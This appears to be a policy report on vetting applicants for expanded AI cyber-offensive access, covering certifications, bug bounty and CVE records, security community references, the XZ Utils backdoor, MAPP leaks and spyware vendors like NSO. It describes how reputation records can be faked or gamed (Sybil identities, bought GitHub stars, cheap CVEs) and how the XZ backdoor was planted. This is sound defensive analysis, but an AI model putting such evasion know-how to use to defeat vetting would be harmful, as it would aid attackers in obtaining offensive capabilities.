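CREST's procedure for recognising an OSCP is a good model. The candidate provides an OffSec student number and a link to the digital badge, and authorises CREST and OffSec to share the candidate's exam history. CREST expects to finish within five days. An AI developer could ask testers for the same consent, and for permission to be told if the issuer later revokes the certificate. That would take longer than checking a badge page, but Red Team Access already has a two-week target.

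The reviewer should compare the name on the issuer's record with the tester's government ID. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because some people change their names when they marry, and many Arabic, Chinese and Russian names can be written several ways in the Latin alphabet. The student number can resolve most of these mismatches without forcing an honest tester to retake an exam.

An ordinary OSCP never expires, so checking for an expiry date is not enough. Anthropic publishes no maximum age for certifications. CREST's equivalency programme does not accept an OSCP more than three years old. A developer could apply the same limit but exempt testers who have a recent report or published research, which would spare experienced testers another exam they don't need.

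The most important step is to confirm that the certified testers work for the applicant and know about the application. Badge pages are often public, so a shell company could list two strangers whose certifications are genuine. Anthropic tells applicants that the name on their evidence must match the person or organisation it is verifying, but its published list includes no requirement that each certified tester confirm anything. A reviewer should contact both testers through details the company didn't supply, such as a professional profile that predates the application, and have them prove their identity. The reviewer can then ask what they test and which client approved the work. Their answers might also expose an employer like Bastion Secure.

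## Bug bounty records, CVE credits and public code as evidence

A testing firm with a recent CVE credit can apply for Red Team Access without accreditation or certified testers. Anthropic also lets applicants link to bug bounty profiles, as long as reviewers can open them. These records grow slowly as outsiders accept individual pieces of work, and their value depends on who accepted the work and what they agreed to.

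### Who has to agree before a record appears

On a bounty platform, the organisation that receives a report decides whether it is valid. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, every account starts with 100 points. A valid report adds 7, a report closed as not applicable subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10. A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with that programme's average payment.

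This makes points hard to compare between programmes. If a programme pays $200 on average with a standard deviation of $100, a $300 bounty earns the full 50 points. If the average is $5,000 and the standard deviation is $4,000, the bounty must be $9,000 to earn the same points. Other platforms use different scoring systems. For example, HackenProof's *Points Guide* sets fixed amounts, from 10 points for a low-severity flaw to 100 for a critical one.

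Totals also don't show how often a tester is wrong. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* describes two testers, Alice and Bob, who each have 141 points. Alice averages 4.6 points per report and Bob averages 2.09, out of a possible 7. Alice's bounties have also been larger relative to what their programmes usually pay. A reviewer should ask for these averages, which are more informative than the total.

CVE numbers come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign numbers and publish records within an agreed scope. Many are software makers, but bounty platforms, research groups and vulnerability databases can be CNAs too. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the software's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If it refuses or stays silent for 72 hours about a flaw that is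 already public, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, have another CNA assign the number. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning one. A CVE record therefore doesn't always mean the maker agreed.

When the maker does take part, it can do a lot of work before agreeing. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) described the process at curl, the widely used data-transfer tool whose development he leads. Seven experienced maintainers assessed incoming reports, sometimes over several days, and accepted only a small fraction as vulnerabilities. They then worked out the severity with the reporter.

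Credit is optional in a CVE record, so a missing name is weak evidence that a researcher didn't report the flaw. According to measurements quoted in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* (Greg KH, 2026), GitHub asks reporters to accept credit before displaying it on an advisory but leaves it out of the machine-readable copies. The US National Vulnerability Database omits credits. A reviewer who searches only these databases could reject an honest researcher, so the vendor's own advisory is a better place to check.

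Anthropic accepts a CNA listing as proof too. The CVE Program must approve an organisation's scope before listing it, but this approval is mainly evidence that the organisation can handle vulnerability records. A research group with CNA status can assign CVE numbers to its own discoveries in products that no other CNA covers, so its CVE credits may not be independent. Supervision of CNAs is still developing. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for September include a plan for stronger penalties, up to removal, for CNAs that break the rules.

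Public code is the easiest of these records to create alone. Git, the version control software used for most public code, lets contributors enter any name, email address and date. Work in a person's own repository may demonstrate skill, but nobody else had to approve it. A change that another project's maintainer reviewed and merged is better evidence.

| Record | Who had to agree | What the agreement leaves open |
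|---|---|---|
| Bounty points | The organisation that received the report | Who did the work, and who else received the flaw |
| CVE credit from the software's maker | The maker's security team | The same |
| CVE credit through an outside database | The database's staff | Whether the maker accepts that the flaw exists |
| CNA listing | The CVE Program | Testing skill and the choice of clients |
| Code merged into another project | At least one maintainer | The contributor's real name and motives |
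| GitHub stars | Anyone with an account | Whether the code is any good, or whether anyone uses it |

### When a record is better than a certificate

A respected bug bounty record usually takes years to build, while a tester can earn an OSCP certification in months. Outsiders also accepted the work in it because it was useful to them. A tester who misbehaves risks losing the record's benefits, though this risk matters less if the tester can easily start again under another name.

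Friedman and Resnick modelled this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people meet repeatedly and can cooperate or cheat, but anyone can freely return under a new name. Cooperation survives only if people treat newcomers badly for a while, because otherwise a cheat would change names. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, which is the social cost in the title. Friedman and Resnick suggest entry fees, or a trusted body that gives each person one pseudonym that they cannot replace.

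On HackerOne, an account that falls below 100 points has a worse score than a new one, but a high score makes an account worth keeping because it can bring invitations to private programmes. If those invitations earn a tester $3,000 a month more than a newcomer, and rebuilding the record would take 18 months, losing the account would cost up to $54,000. That should deter someone who could make $10,000 by misusing a model, but not someone offered $500,000.

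For a holder to forfeit a record, somebody must also find the misuse and report it to whoever controls the record. If Anthropic closes an account for misuse, HackerOne may not hear of it. A CVE credit is even harder to lose, because it acknowledges a past discovery and normally stays in place whatever the finder does later.

Independent confirmation can also fail through a Sybil attack, in which one person runs many identities that appear to be separate people. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a system can't rule this out without a central authority to tie each identity to one person, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because if a system requires three members to vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with three accepted identities can add as many more as they like.

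An AI developer that checks photo IDs can act as the central authority for its own accounts, but it still has to connect the verified person to the outside record they claim. It could ask the applicant to post a one-time code on the HackerOne or GitHub profile. This proves that the applicant currently controls the profile, but they may have bought it recently.

### Fake stars, empty CVEs and machine-written reports

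GitHub stars are the weakest of these records, because users can award them with a click and merchants sell them in batches. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same sets of repositories within 30-day windows.

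A study of GitHub found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. After removing doubtful cases, it counted 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns, involving about 301,000 accounts. At the peak in July 2024, repositories with such campaigns made up 16.66% of those that received at least 50 stars that month. By January 2025, GitHub or the owners had deleted about 90% of the campaign repositories, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that the detection method mostly found real abuse.

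Sellers of fake stars also appear to star popular projects they have no connection with, to make their accounts look normal, so a few suspicious stars on an applicant's project are no reason to distrust the applicant. The sellers' accounts rarely opened issues, proposed code changes or wrote comments, which are harder to fake. Reviewers should therefore ignore star counts and read the discussions around merged code.

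CVE records can also be weak evidence. In August 2023, one appeared for an old curl bug in the setting that controls the delay between retries. The National Vulnerability Database first scored it 9.8 out of 10, although the curl project had fixed it in 2019 as an ordinary bug and did not consider it a vulnerability. The project became a CVE Numbering Authority in January 2024, partly to get control over such claims.

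People can also get CVE numbers through outside databases. In *CVE Numbering Authority*, VulDB invites the public to submit flaws and request CVEs, and describes itself as one of the most active CNAs. This is useful when a maker ignores a serious flaw, but people can also collect CVEs for bugs in student projects that hardly anyone runs. The rules forbid CVEs for flaws deliberately put into teaching software, but not for a beginner's mistakes. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported that the year's total had reached six figures by mid-November, so a reviewer can't treat a credit as rare.

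AI made it easy to submit bad reports to bounty programmes too. In 2025 curl received many reports describing nonexistent functions and crashes. The project added a question about AI use, but according to LWN, people stopped answering it honestly after three or four reports. It also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day, as Friedman and Resnick would predict. curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026.

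Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, said that junk reports were no longer a problem after curl returned to HackerOne in March. But the volume kept growing, and the project received about ten reports a day for several days in October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

### What one CVE credit proves in 2026

A CVE credit used to suggest that the finder had spent days or weeks studying a program. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that, by October 2026, all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. A working demonstration of a flaw, once difficult to produce, now took "just a prompt or two".

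Automated scanners can supply findings in bulk. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which checks open-source projects that sign up for it, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Anyone who had submitted the same batch under their own name could now list five accepted vulnerabilities.

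Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give a simple formula for the cost of each confirmed finding:

cost per finding = (C<sub>G</sub> + C<sub>V</sub>) ÷ (N<sub>c</sub> × π<sub>s</sub>)

AI has made it possible to generate candidate vulnerability reports with little effort, but much of the expertise is needed to check which ones are real. In curl's case, one in nine of 45 candidates was a real vulnerability, so if each report took an hour to check, each confirmed vulnerability took nine hours of validation. A public credit doesn't show whether the researcher discarded the bad candidates privately or left the maintainers to do it.

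Pesoli and colleagues also distinguish an accepted vulnerability from an exploitable one, and both from an exploit chain that gives an attacker control. A CVE credit proves only that somebody accepted the vulnerability. Red Team Access covers exploit development, so even as evidence of the relevant skill, the credit is indirect.

Anthropic requires the credit to be recent, which helps show that a firm is still active but favours credits from the period when they were easiest to earn. A high-severity credit from 2022 is better evidence of personal skill than a recent one. Anthropic could also ask for an older credit, or for several from unrelated makers, with an exception for new firms that can explain their work.

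The most useful test would be a short call in which the credited person explains how an attacker could reach the flaw and why the fix works. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the code their AI agents wrote, and a call would expose this fairly quickly. Using AI should not count against an applicant who does understand the result, since they are applying to use more of it. For curl reports, a reviewer can prepare by reading how the applicant responded to the maintainers' questions, because the project has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public since 26 October (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

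### How Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. Russ Cox reconstructed what followed in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

More useful patches came over the next few months. In April 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept them, and in May another, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. Kumar kept pressing for a new maintainer. Neither account had much history elsewhere, and many investigators think Jia Tan's operators ran both, which would make this a small Sybil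 attack on a volunteer maintainer.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time. Jia Tan also became the project's main contact for OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service. In June an account called Hans Jansen contributed a feature that the backdoor later used. In July Jia Tan got OSS-Fuzz to switch that feature off during its tests, giving a plausible technical reason.

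In February 2024 Jia Tan hid the backdoor's code inside files that looked like test data. A script that was in the release package but not in the public repository extracted the code during the build. On some Linux systems the remote login service, SSH, loaded the altered library. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the machine without logging in. Jia Tan published one infected version on 24 February and another on 9 March. Jansen urged Debian, a major Linux distribution, to adopt the second.

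Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable releases. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Before February 2024, a reviewer checking Jia Tan's record would have seen more than two years of mostly useful work and the trust of the project's founder. Anthropic lists open-source maintainers among those who can apply for Defense Access, and Jia Tan would have fit that description. The photo ID requirement would have been the main obstacle, although a government could have assigned the role to an employee with a real passport.

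The record did not deter misuse because misuse could gain something worth more. At $200,000 a year, 28 months of a developer's time would cost about $470,000. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a method of breaking into iPhones. A secret way into servers around the world could plausibly be worth as much to a government, which would then be willing to give up a good reputation to get it.

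A reviewer could have noticed that almost all of the trust came from one person and that the accounts calling for change had no history. Asking maintainers of other projects about Jia Tan would have helped a little, but it might also have produced more praise, because libarchive had accepted a Jia Tan change in 2021 that made its error messages less safe.

### Chinese contests and Western credits

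Jia Tan did useful work to gain trust for a later attack. Researchers can also do real work for software makers while their employers serve a state. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024), by Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, follows Chinese researchers through international hacking contests and the bounty programmes of companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. They were among the best in the world, and a fairly small group of them produced much of the work. Many worked for Chinese security companies that also supply the government with vulnerabilities or services.

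In 2018 China stopped its researchers from competing in hacking contests abroad, and the Tianfu Cup began in China that November. i-SOON's leaders later discussed software flaws demonstrated at the contest. At the first Tianfu Cup, a researcher from the security company Qihoo 360 won $200,000 for taking control of an iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws he used in January 2019 and credited him. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that, before the fix, Chinese intelligence had used the same exploit to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

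Apple's credit was accurate, but it could not show who else had received the flaws. No public evidence shows that the researcher chose this use of the flaws or knew about it. Benincasa's evidence mostly links employers, contests and legal duties to the state, so it is a reason to ask about a person's current obligations but not proof of disloyalty.

Contest participants may not know what they are working on. In *Capture the (Red) Flag* (2024), Dakota Cary and Benincasa described the Zhujian Cup, a student contest that a Chinese university with military ties ran in the winter of 2023–24. Participants had to promise secrecy, delete any data they obtained and remove any backdoors they had left. Cary and Benincasa suspected that the students had attacked a real target, since these rules would be strange for an exercise on practice machines. A prize from such a contest demonstrates skill, but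 the winner may be unable to explain how they earned it.

An accurate record therefore shows ability and past cooperation, but it doesn't establish the applicant's current loyalty. If the applicant's employer must share vulnerabilities with a government, the reviewer should ask who learns of a vulnerability before the vendor does, and whether the applicant could refuse to hand over work done with the model.

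### Scoring three records

Ortega, Teo and Varga are fictitious testers, each put forward by a small firm that wants Red Team Access. The reviewer scores every CVE credit with three numbers multiplied together:

- **Severity:** 1 for low, 3 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical, the same proportions that HackenProof uses.
- **Confirmation:** 1 if the software's maker accepted the flaw, 0.2 if only an outside database did, and 0 if the applicant's own organisation issued the number without outside agreement.
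- **Age:** 1 for a credit from before 2026 and 0.5 for a later one, because AI now does more of the work.

| Applicant | Record | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | 12 credits from five makers, 2017 to 2024: 4 low, 6 medium, 2 high | 4 + 18 + 10 | 32 |
| Teo | 30 low-severity credits, all from 2026: 6 confirmed by makers, 24 only by a database | (6 × 0.5) + (24 × 0.2 × 0.5) | 5.4 |
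| Varga | 5 credits from two large makers, 2022 to 2025: 2 high, 3 critical | 10 + 30 | 40 |

Teo has the most credits but by far the lowest score. That score depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. Without the reductions for age and weak confirmation, Teo would have 30 points, almost as many as Ortega. A reviewer should therefore use the score to decide what to ask next, and never as an automatic pass mark.

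Ortega has shown enough skill, so the reviewer can move on to the firm's clients and ownership. Teo may be a talented beginner who started this year, so the reviewer should ask Teo to explain two of the six confirmed flaws before deciding. Varga has the best record but works part-time for a company that sells exploits to a government it will not name. The reviewer should hold the application until Varga explains what that company is entitled to receive, because another critical CVE would not resolve this.

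## References from vetted security communities

Security teams have shared sensitive information in closed groups for decades, and these groups usually admit newcomers on the recommendation of people who know them. Anthropic relies on this vetting when it accepts full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) as sufficient proof that a testing firm is suitable for Red Team Access. A CVE credit shows that somebody accepted an applicant's work, but a good reference can also describe how the applicant handles other people's confidential information.

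### How the groups admit members

FIRST passed 820 member teams in more than 110 countries during 2025, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Its full members are teams, usually the group that handles attacks on a company, university or government. FIRST (2023) estimates that joining takes about seven months. The main steps are:

1. The candidate finds two full members to sponsor it. The primary sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organisation.
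2. The candidate rates itself on a maturity model called SIM3. It must reach a minimum level on 11 points, which include a mandate from management, at least three staff, a code of conduct and a process for handling confidential reports.
3. The primary sponsor visits for about a day, in person or by video, and writes a report.
4. Both sponsors sign letters. In FIRST's template, they state that they have worked with the candidate and trust it to contribute.
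5. FIRST's staff and membership committee review the application, then give all members about two weeks to object.
6. The board votes.

An undated flyer from FIRST lists fees of $800 to apply and $2,000 a year, much less than CREST charges. FIRST's process sets no penalty for sponsoring a team that later misbehaves, so a sponsor mainly risks its reputation among the other members. Under older FIRST rules, archived in 2009, two-thirds of the steering committee could suspend or expel a member for breaking the rules, failing to cooperate or not paying, though the member could reply before expulsion.

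Trusted Introducer provides a similar service for TF-CSIRT, a European community of incident response teams. A team first becomes "listed" if the full members vote to support it, according to TF-CSIRT's *Membership Opportunities*. Listing is free. According to TF-CSIRT's *Trusted Introducer*, an accredited team has also committed to defined practices, and a certified team has shown SIM3 auditors from the community that it reaches a set level of maturity. FIRST has adopted part of this framework, so a team that belongs to both groups has not passed two fully independent reviews.

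The linux-distros mailing list gives Linux distributors details of security flaws before they are published. Solar Designer, who runs the list for the open-source security project Openwall, published its first written membership criteria in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists* (2017), three years after a rejected applicant had asked for clear ones. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* requires distributors to have a public record, going back at least a year, of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw's publication. Someone already on the list, or an unaffiliated person who has been active for years on Openwall's public security list, must vouch for one of the distributor's staff. That staff member can then vouch for colleagues. Applications are discussed in public, so a bad recommendation stays in the archive under the name of the person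 who made it.

OPS-TRUST, a group for people who defend internet infrastructure, takes no applications. Members nominate people they already work with, and other members vouch for the nominees.

### What a reference adds, and where it fails

A sponsor who has handled an attack alongside another team knows whether that team kept information confidential, admitted its mistakes and answered the phone at night, none of which appears in company registers or certificates. FIRST's objection period also gives hundreds of teams a chance to report bad experiences with an applicant, which is useful because an applicant who chooses its own referees will leave out anyone it has let down.

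FIRST advises candidates to approach teams they have worked with, so sponsors tend to be friends of the candidate. Suppose each sponsor endorses one bad candidate in five. Two sponsors who judge independently would both endorse only one in 25, but if the second trusts the first, the error rate stays at one in five. FIRST's process makes such reliance more likely, since the secondary sponsor can skip the site visit and use the primary sponsor's account. On linux-distros, outsiders need to know only the first person from each distributor.

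Newcomers can struggle to build the record that vetted communities look for. In January 2017 Solar Designer advised an applicant with no record of participation to get more involved first. Kurt Seifried, a longtime member of the community, asked how, given that there were "very few meaningful on ramps". Solar Designer suggested reviewing the security of software that distributors use, which is useful work but favours people who can afford to do it unpaid. Location matters too, because by FIRST's figures up to about 80 countries have no member team. FIRST's staff can help with introductions, and it suggests that applicants for associate membership meet sponsors at its events. However, travel is expensive and some people will struggle to get a visa.

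A team can also lose its membership for political reasons. FIRST suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2022), one of the suspended teams, objected that the decision damaged trust between experts. Openwall, by contrast, still includes the Russian distributor ALT Linux on its list. A reviewer who finds that a team has lost its membership should therefore ask why before treating the loss as a sign of misconduct.

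Groups can also forget who they have admitted. When a MontaVista employee wrote about the company's place on linux-distros, Seifried (2012) replied that he "honestly forgot you guys were on the list" and didn't think he had ever seen a post from them. Members who never post still receive every unpublished flaw reported to the list. Openwall now expects members to take on some of the list's work, which makes inactivity easier to notice. The *Operating Rules* of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing group, require each member's main contact to report departing staff immediately.

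### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

Microsoft has found that one bad member can expose everyone's material. It started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 because attackers were studying its monthly updates to work out which flaws it had fixed, and antivirus companies had to do the same work just as quickly to protect their customers. MAPP gives these companies details of the flaws before each update, sometimes with proof-of-concept code that demonstrates the flaw. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement.

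Microsoft has investigated or suspected leaks from MAPP at least three times, but it has publicly confirmed only the first.

| Case | What was established | What was only suspected | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Desktop, 2012 | Hangzhou DPtech broke its non-disclosure agreement | Any motive | Microsoft expelled DPtech and tightened its controls |
| Exchange, 2021 | Hackers attacked email servers worldwide | That at least two Chinese members had leaked details | No public finding |
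| SharePoint, 2025 | Hackers breached more than 400 organisations | That a member had leaked details | No public finding; new limits for some members |

In March 2012, demonstration code for a flaw in Windows' Remote Desktop feature appeared online within hours of the update. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised the code as his. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reports that he had given it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to software makers, and that the Initiative denied leaking anything. The code contained markers from Microsoft's security team, so this copy had passed through Microsoft. Microsoft's investigation identified the Chinese vendor DPtech as the source of the leak.

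The evidence on Exchange is much thinner. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft suspected the two members of leaking information that led to the attacks, and that it blamed the attacks on Hafnium, a Chinese espionage group. The article doesn't name the members or describe Microsoft's evidence.

The suspicion that someone in MAPP leaked flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, rests mostly on timing. Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. It disclosed the flaws publicly on 8 July, so the first attackers could not have learned about them from the disclosure. A leak from MAPP would explain how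 they knew. But a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, so the details could have leaked some other way. The attackers could also have found the flaws themselves.

The mass attacks later in July are weaker evidence of a leak. Security Affairs' *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* notes that the first patches were incomplete and that Microsoft released the final ones only on 21 July. By then anyone could have studied the first patches and looked for a way around them. Microsoft blamed Chinese state hackers for some of the attacks, and Beijing denied the accusation. Microsoft said it had "multiple working theories" about the cause and did not publish its findings.

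Microsoft restricted some members' access that same month without waiting for proof of a leak. It stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that, like China, require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. It said it would send them a general description at the same time as the patches. Under the current rules, these members get general information six hours before an update. Other members can get guidance 24 hours ahead, or five days ahead once they have a good record. Applicants must disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties. Microsoft still listed at least ten Chinese companies as partners in June 2026.

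This rule seems fair because the reporting law binds honest and dishonest firms alike, and Microsoft doesn't have to accuse anyone. However, these firms' customers may get protection later. The rule also won't stop a member in another country from leaking, or reveal a member's other interests. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reported that Qi An Xin, a large Chinese security company and MAPP partner, owned 13% of i-SOON, the hacking contractor. No public evidence shows that Qi An Xin passed Microsoft's information to i-SOON, but a reviewer who treated MAPP membership as a character reference would have missed the connection.

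### What an AI developer could copy

AI developers could require two sponsors who are independent of each other and of the applicant. The sponsors should have different employers and owners, and neither should depend on the applicant for business. Each should answer the reviewer's questions before seeing the other's answers. Honest firms without contacts would need another way to qualify, such as a trial period in a lower access tier.

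Making sponsors liable is harder to get right. Suppose a sponsor would lose a year of access, worth $200,000 to it, if a firm it recommended misused a model. Even a 1% chance of misuse would give the sponsor an expected loss of $2,000 for an unpaid favour. Many sponsors would then recommend only close friends, and access would depend even more on personal connections. A milder penalty would be to bar the sponsor from recommending others for a year and recheck the firms it had already recommended.

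Sponsors should also be able to withdraw a recommendation confidentially. FIRST's older rules required its liaisons, who joined as individuals rather than as teams, to keep an active sponsor for as long as they belonged. A developer could treat a withdrawn recommendation as a reason to review the firm but not to expel it, since the sponsor may have withdrawn it only because the two had become competitors.

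The closed groups also limit the damage a bad member can do. Openwall lets flaws stay secret on its lists for at most 14 days, and members may share them only with colleagues who need them to protect users and who accept the same terms. Microsoft requires MAPP members to give feedback on its data 10 days after each update, and to report after 30 days which flaws they have built protections against. A developer could similarly approve a new testing firm for one named job and ask for a short report on the results before approving more. This would take an honest firm little effort, and a firm with no real clients would struggle to provide it.

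Marked copies can identify a leaker more precisely than the markers in the 2012 code, which pointed only to Microsoft and its partners. A document with two possible wordings in each of seven places has 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, versions, enough to give each of 100 recipients their own. But two recipients could find the differences by comparing copies, and a leaker could paraphrase the whole document.

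This would work for confidential reports that a developer shares with its partners. For exploits that users create with a model, the nearest equivalent is to keep a record of the model's answers and compare them with code found in an attack. Anthropic keeps these records for most approved users but exempts some organisations, so it could not trace an exploit to those organisations this way. An attacker could also rewrite the code before using it.

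Expulsion works best when a member has broken a clear rule, as DPtech had. When a developer only suspects misuse, it should be able to suspend access immediately, but it should then give the firm a deadline and a chance to reply. Otherwise an honest firm could lose access because it happened to know about a flaw shortly before an attack.

### What full FIRST membership is worth

Full membership is good evidence that a team exists, has at least three people and is known to others in the field. It is better evidence than a recent CVE credit, which an applicant may have earned with an AI tool and no outside contacts. Tidewrack, the fictitious firm with two founders, would have too few staff to qualify. To join, organised criminals would have to maintain a convincing incident response team for months and deceive or bribe two sponsors.

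The 11 points required for FIRST membership concern how a team responds to incidents or to flaws in its company's products. Membership was never meant to certify penetration testers, and none of the points covers whether the team can break into a system, whether its clients authorise the work or who owns the firm. A company could have an excellent incident response team and a separate testing department that FIRST's sponsors never met.

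The security check is also less thorough than it may appear. *Site Visit* (Ruefle, Rajnovic et al., 2020) describes the visit as partly a way to ensure that a candidate will protect the information FIRST shares. Under the 2023 process, a candidate must have a procedure for handling confidential information, but the sponsor doesn't have to inspect the candidate's premises, networks or access controls. FIRST claims no authority over how a team operates once it has joined.

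States have an easier route than criminals because many governments run incident response teams, some of which are full members. Two teams under the same government could sponsor a contractor that works for its intelligence service. The requirement for an outside sponsor would not prevent this if the contractor and the sponsors were formally separate organisations. Other members could object, but only if they knew about the connection.

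Anthropic should therefore accept full FIRST membership as proof that a firm is established, but also ask for evidence about the people who will use the model. A redacted test report and a call with the head of testing would usually be enough. The reviewer should also contact the primary sponsor, using details from FIRST's directory, and ask whether it has ever let the firm's testers into its network. If the sponsor knows only the incident response team, that should not count against the applicant, and the reviewer can ask for a client who has worked with the testers.

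## Applications from spyware vendors and hack-for-hire firms

A spyware company could submit an entirely truthful application. It might have a valid registration, declared owners, excellent engineers and government permission to export. Companies such as i-SOON concealed their state customers with dull contract titles, but spyware vendors usually advertise that they sell to governments. More checks on identity or skill won't settle such an application, because the reviewer has to decide whether an AI developer should support that kind of work.

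### Who agrees to the intrusion

Several trades need the same skill at breaking into phones and computers, but they differ in what they sell, who buys it and whether the target's owner has consented.

| Business | What it sells | Usual customer | Has the target's owner agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | A report on weaknesses | The organisation that owns the systems | Yes, in writing |
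| Exploit broker | Secret, working exploits bought from researchers | Governments, spyware vendors, other brokers | No, and the broker may never learn who the target is |
| Commercial spyware vendor | A complete system for taking over phones | Police and intelligence agencies | No, though a judge may have approved the intrusion |
| Hack-for-hire firm | Stolen emails and passwords | Private detectives, companies, people in lawsuits | No, and usually nobody with legal authority has either |

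The target's consent distinguishes spyware vendors and hack-for-hire firms from penetration testers better than the product or type of customer does. The same exploit could appear in a tester's report or inside spyware, and governments hire ordinary penetration testers too. Consent is different from legal authority, because a warrant can make an intrusion lawful without the phone's owner agreeing. A developer that wants to support police hacking should decide to do so openly. Otherwise one reviewer may read "authorised" as including warrants while another does not.

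Exploit brokers are the easiest of these to mistake for defenders, because they and their suppliers do real vulnerability research. Unlike the Zero Day Initiative, brokers who sell to attackers don't report flaws to software makers, because an exploit loses most of its value once the maker fixes the flaw. They often pay researchers in instalments that stop if a fix appears. A reviewer can therefore ask what share of last year's findings the applicant reported to the makers.

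Exploits can also be resold several times, and one employee of a US defence contractor sold some to a Russian broker. The US government has penalised at least one company for this kind of trade. In 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a Singapore firm, Computer Security Initiative Consultancy, to its Entity List on the grounds that it trafficked in tools for unauthorised access (*Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List*, 2021).

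### NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Israel controls which governments may buy it. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now has pointed out that Israel approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*). An export licence proves that the licensing government accepted a customer, perhaps for diplomatic reasons, but it is weak evidence of how the customer will behave.

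Researchers documented abuse long before any government acted. In June 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had targeted Mexican journalists, lawyers and a child with Pegasus, NSO's spyware. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which eleven organisations submitted in a case against NSO, cites this and dozens of other investigations. Lee (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, lists others that found spying on pro-democracy campaigners in Thailand and human rights groups in Jordan. The United States put NSO on its Entity List, an export blacklist, in November 2021. A reviewer who checked only that list would have found nothing against NSO for more than four years after Citizen Lab's report.

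WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 targets. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) describes how NSO reverse-engineered WhatsApp's software, built a modified version and used it to install Pegasus through WhatsApp's own servers. NSO repeatedly redesigned its method to get past WhatsApp's security fixes. When a lawyer asked NSO's vice-president of research whether the company still worked to circumvent WhatsApp's security, he answered, "this is our business". If an applicant gave a similar answer in a vetting interview, the reviewer would know that the company targets systems without their owners' consent.

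The court found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to roughly nine times the compensation, for a total of $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). She also permanently barred NSO from WhatsApp. NSO had said a ban could put it out of business, but the ban does not apply to its customers, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO has appealed the liability ruling, the damages and the ban.

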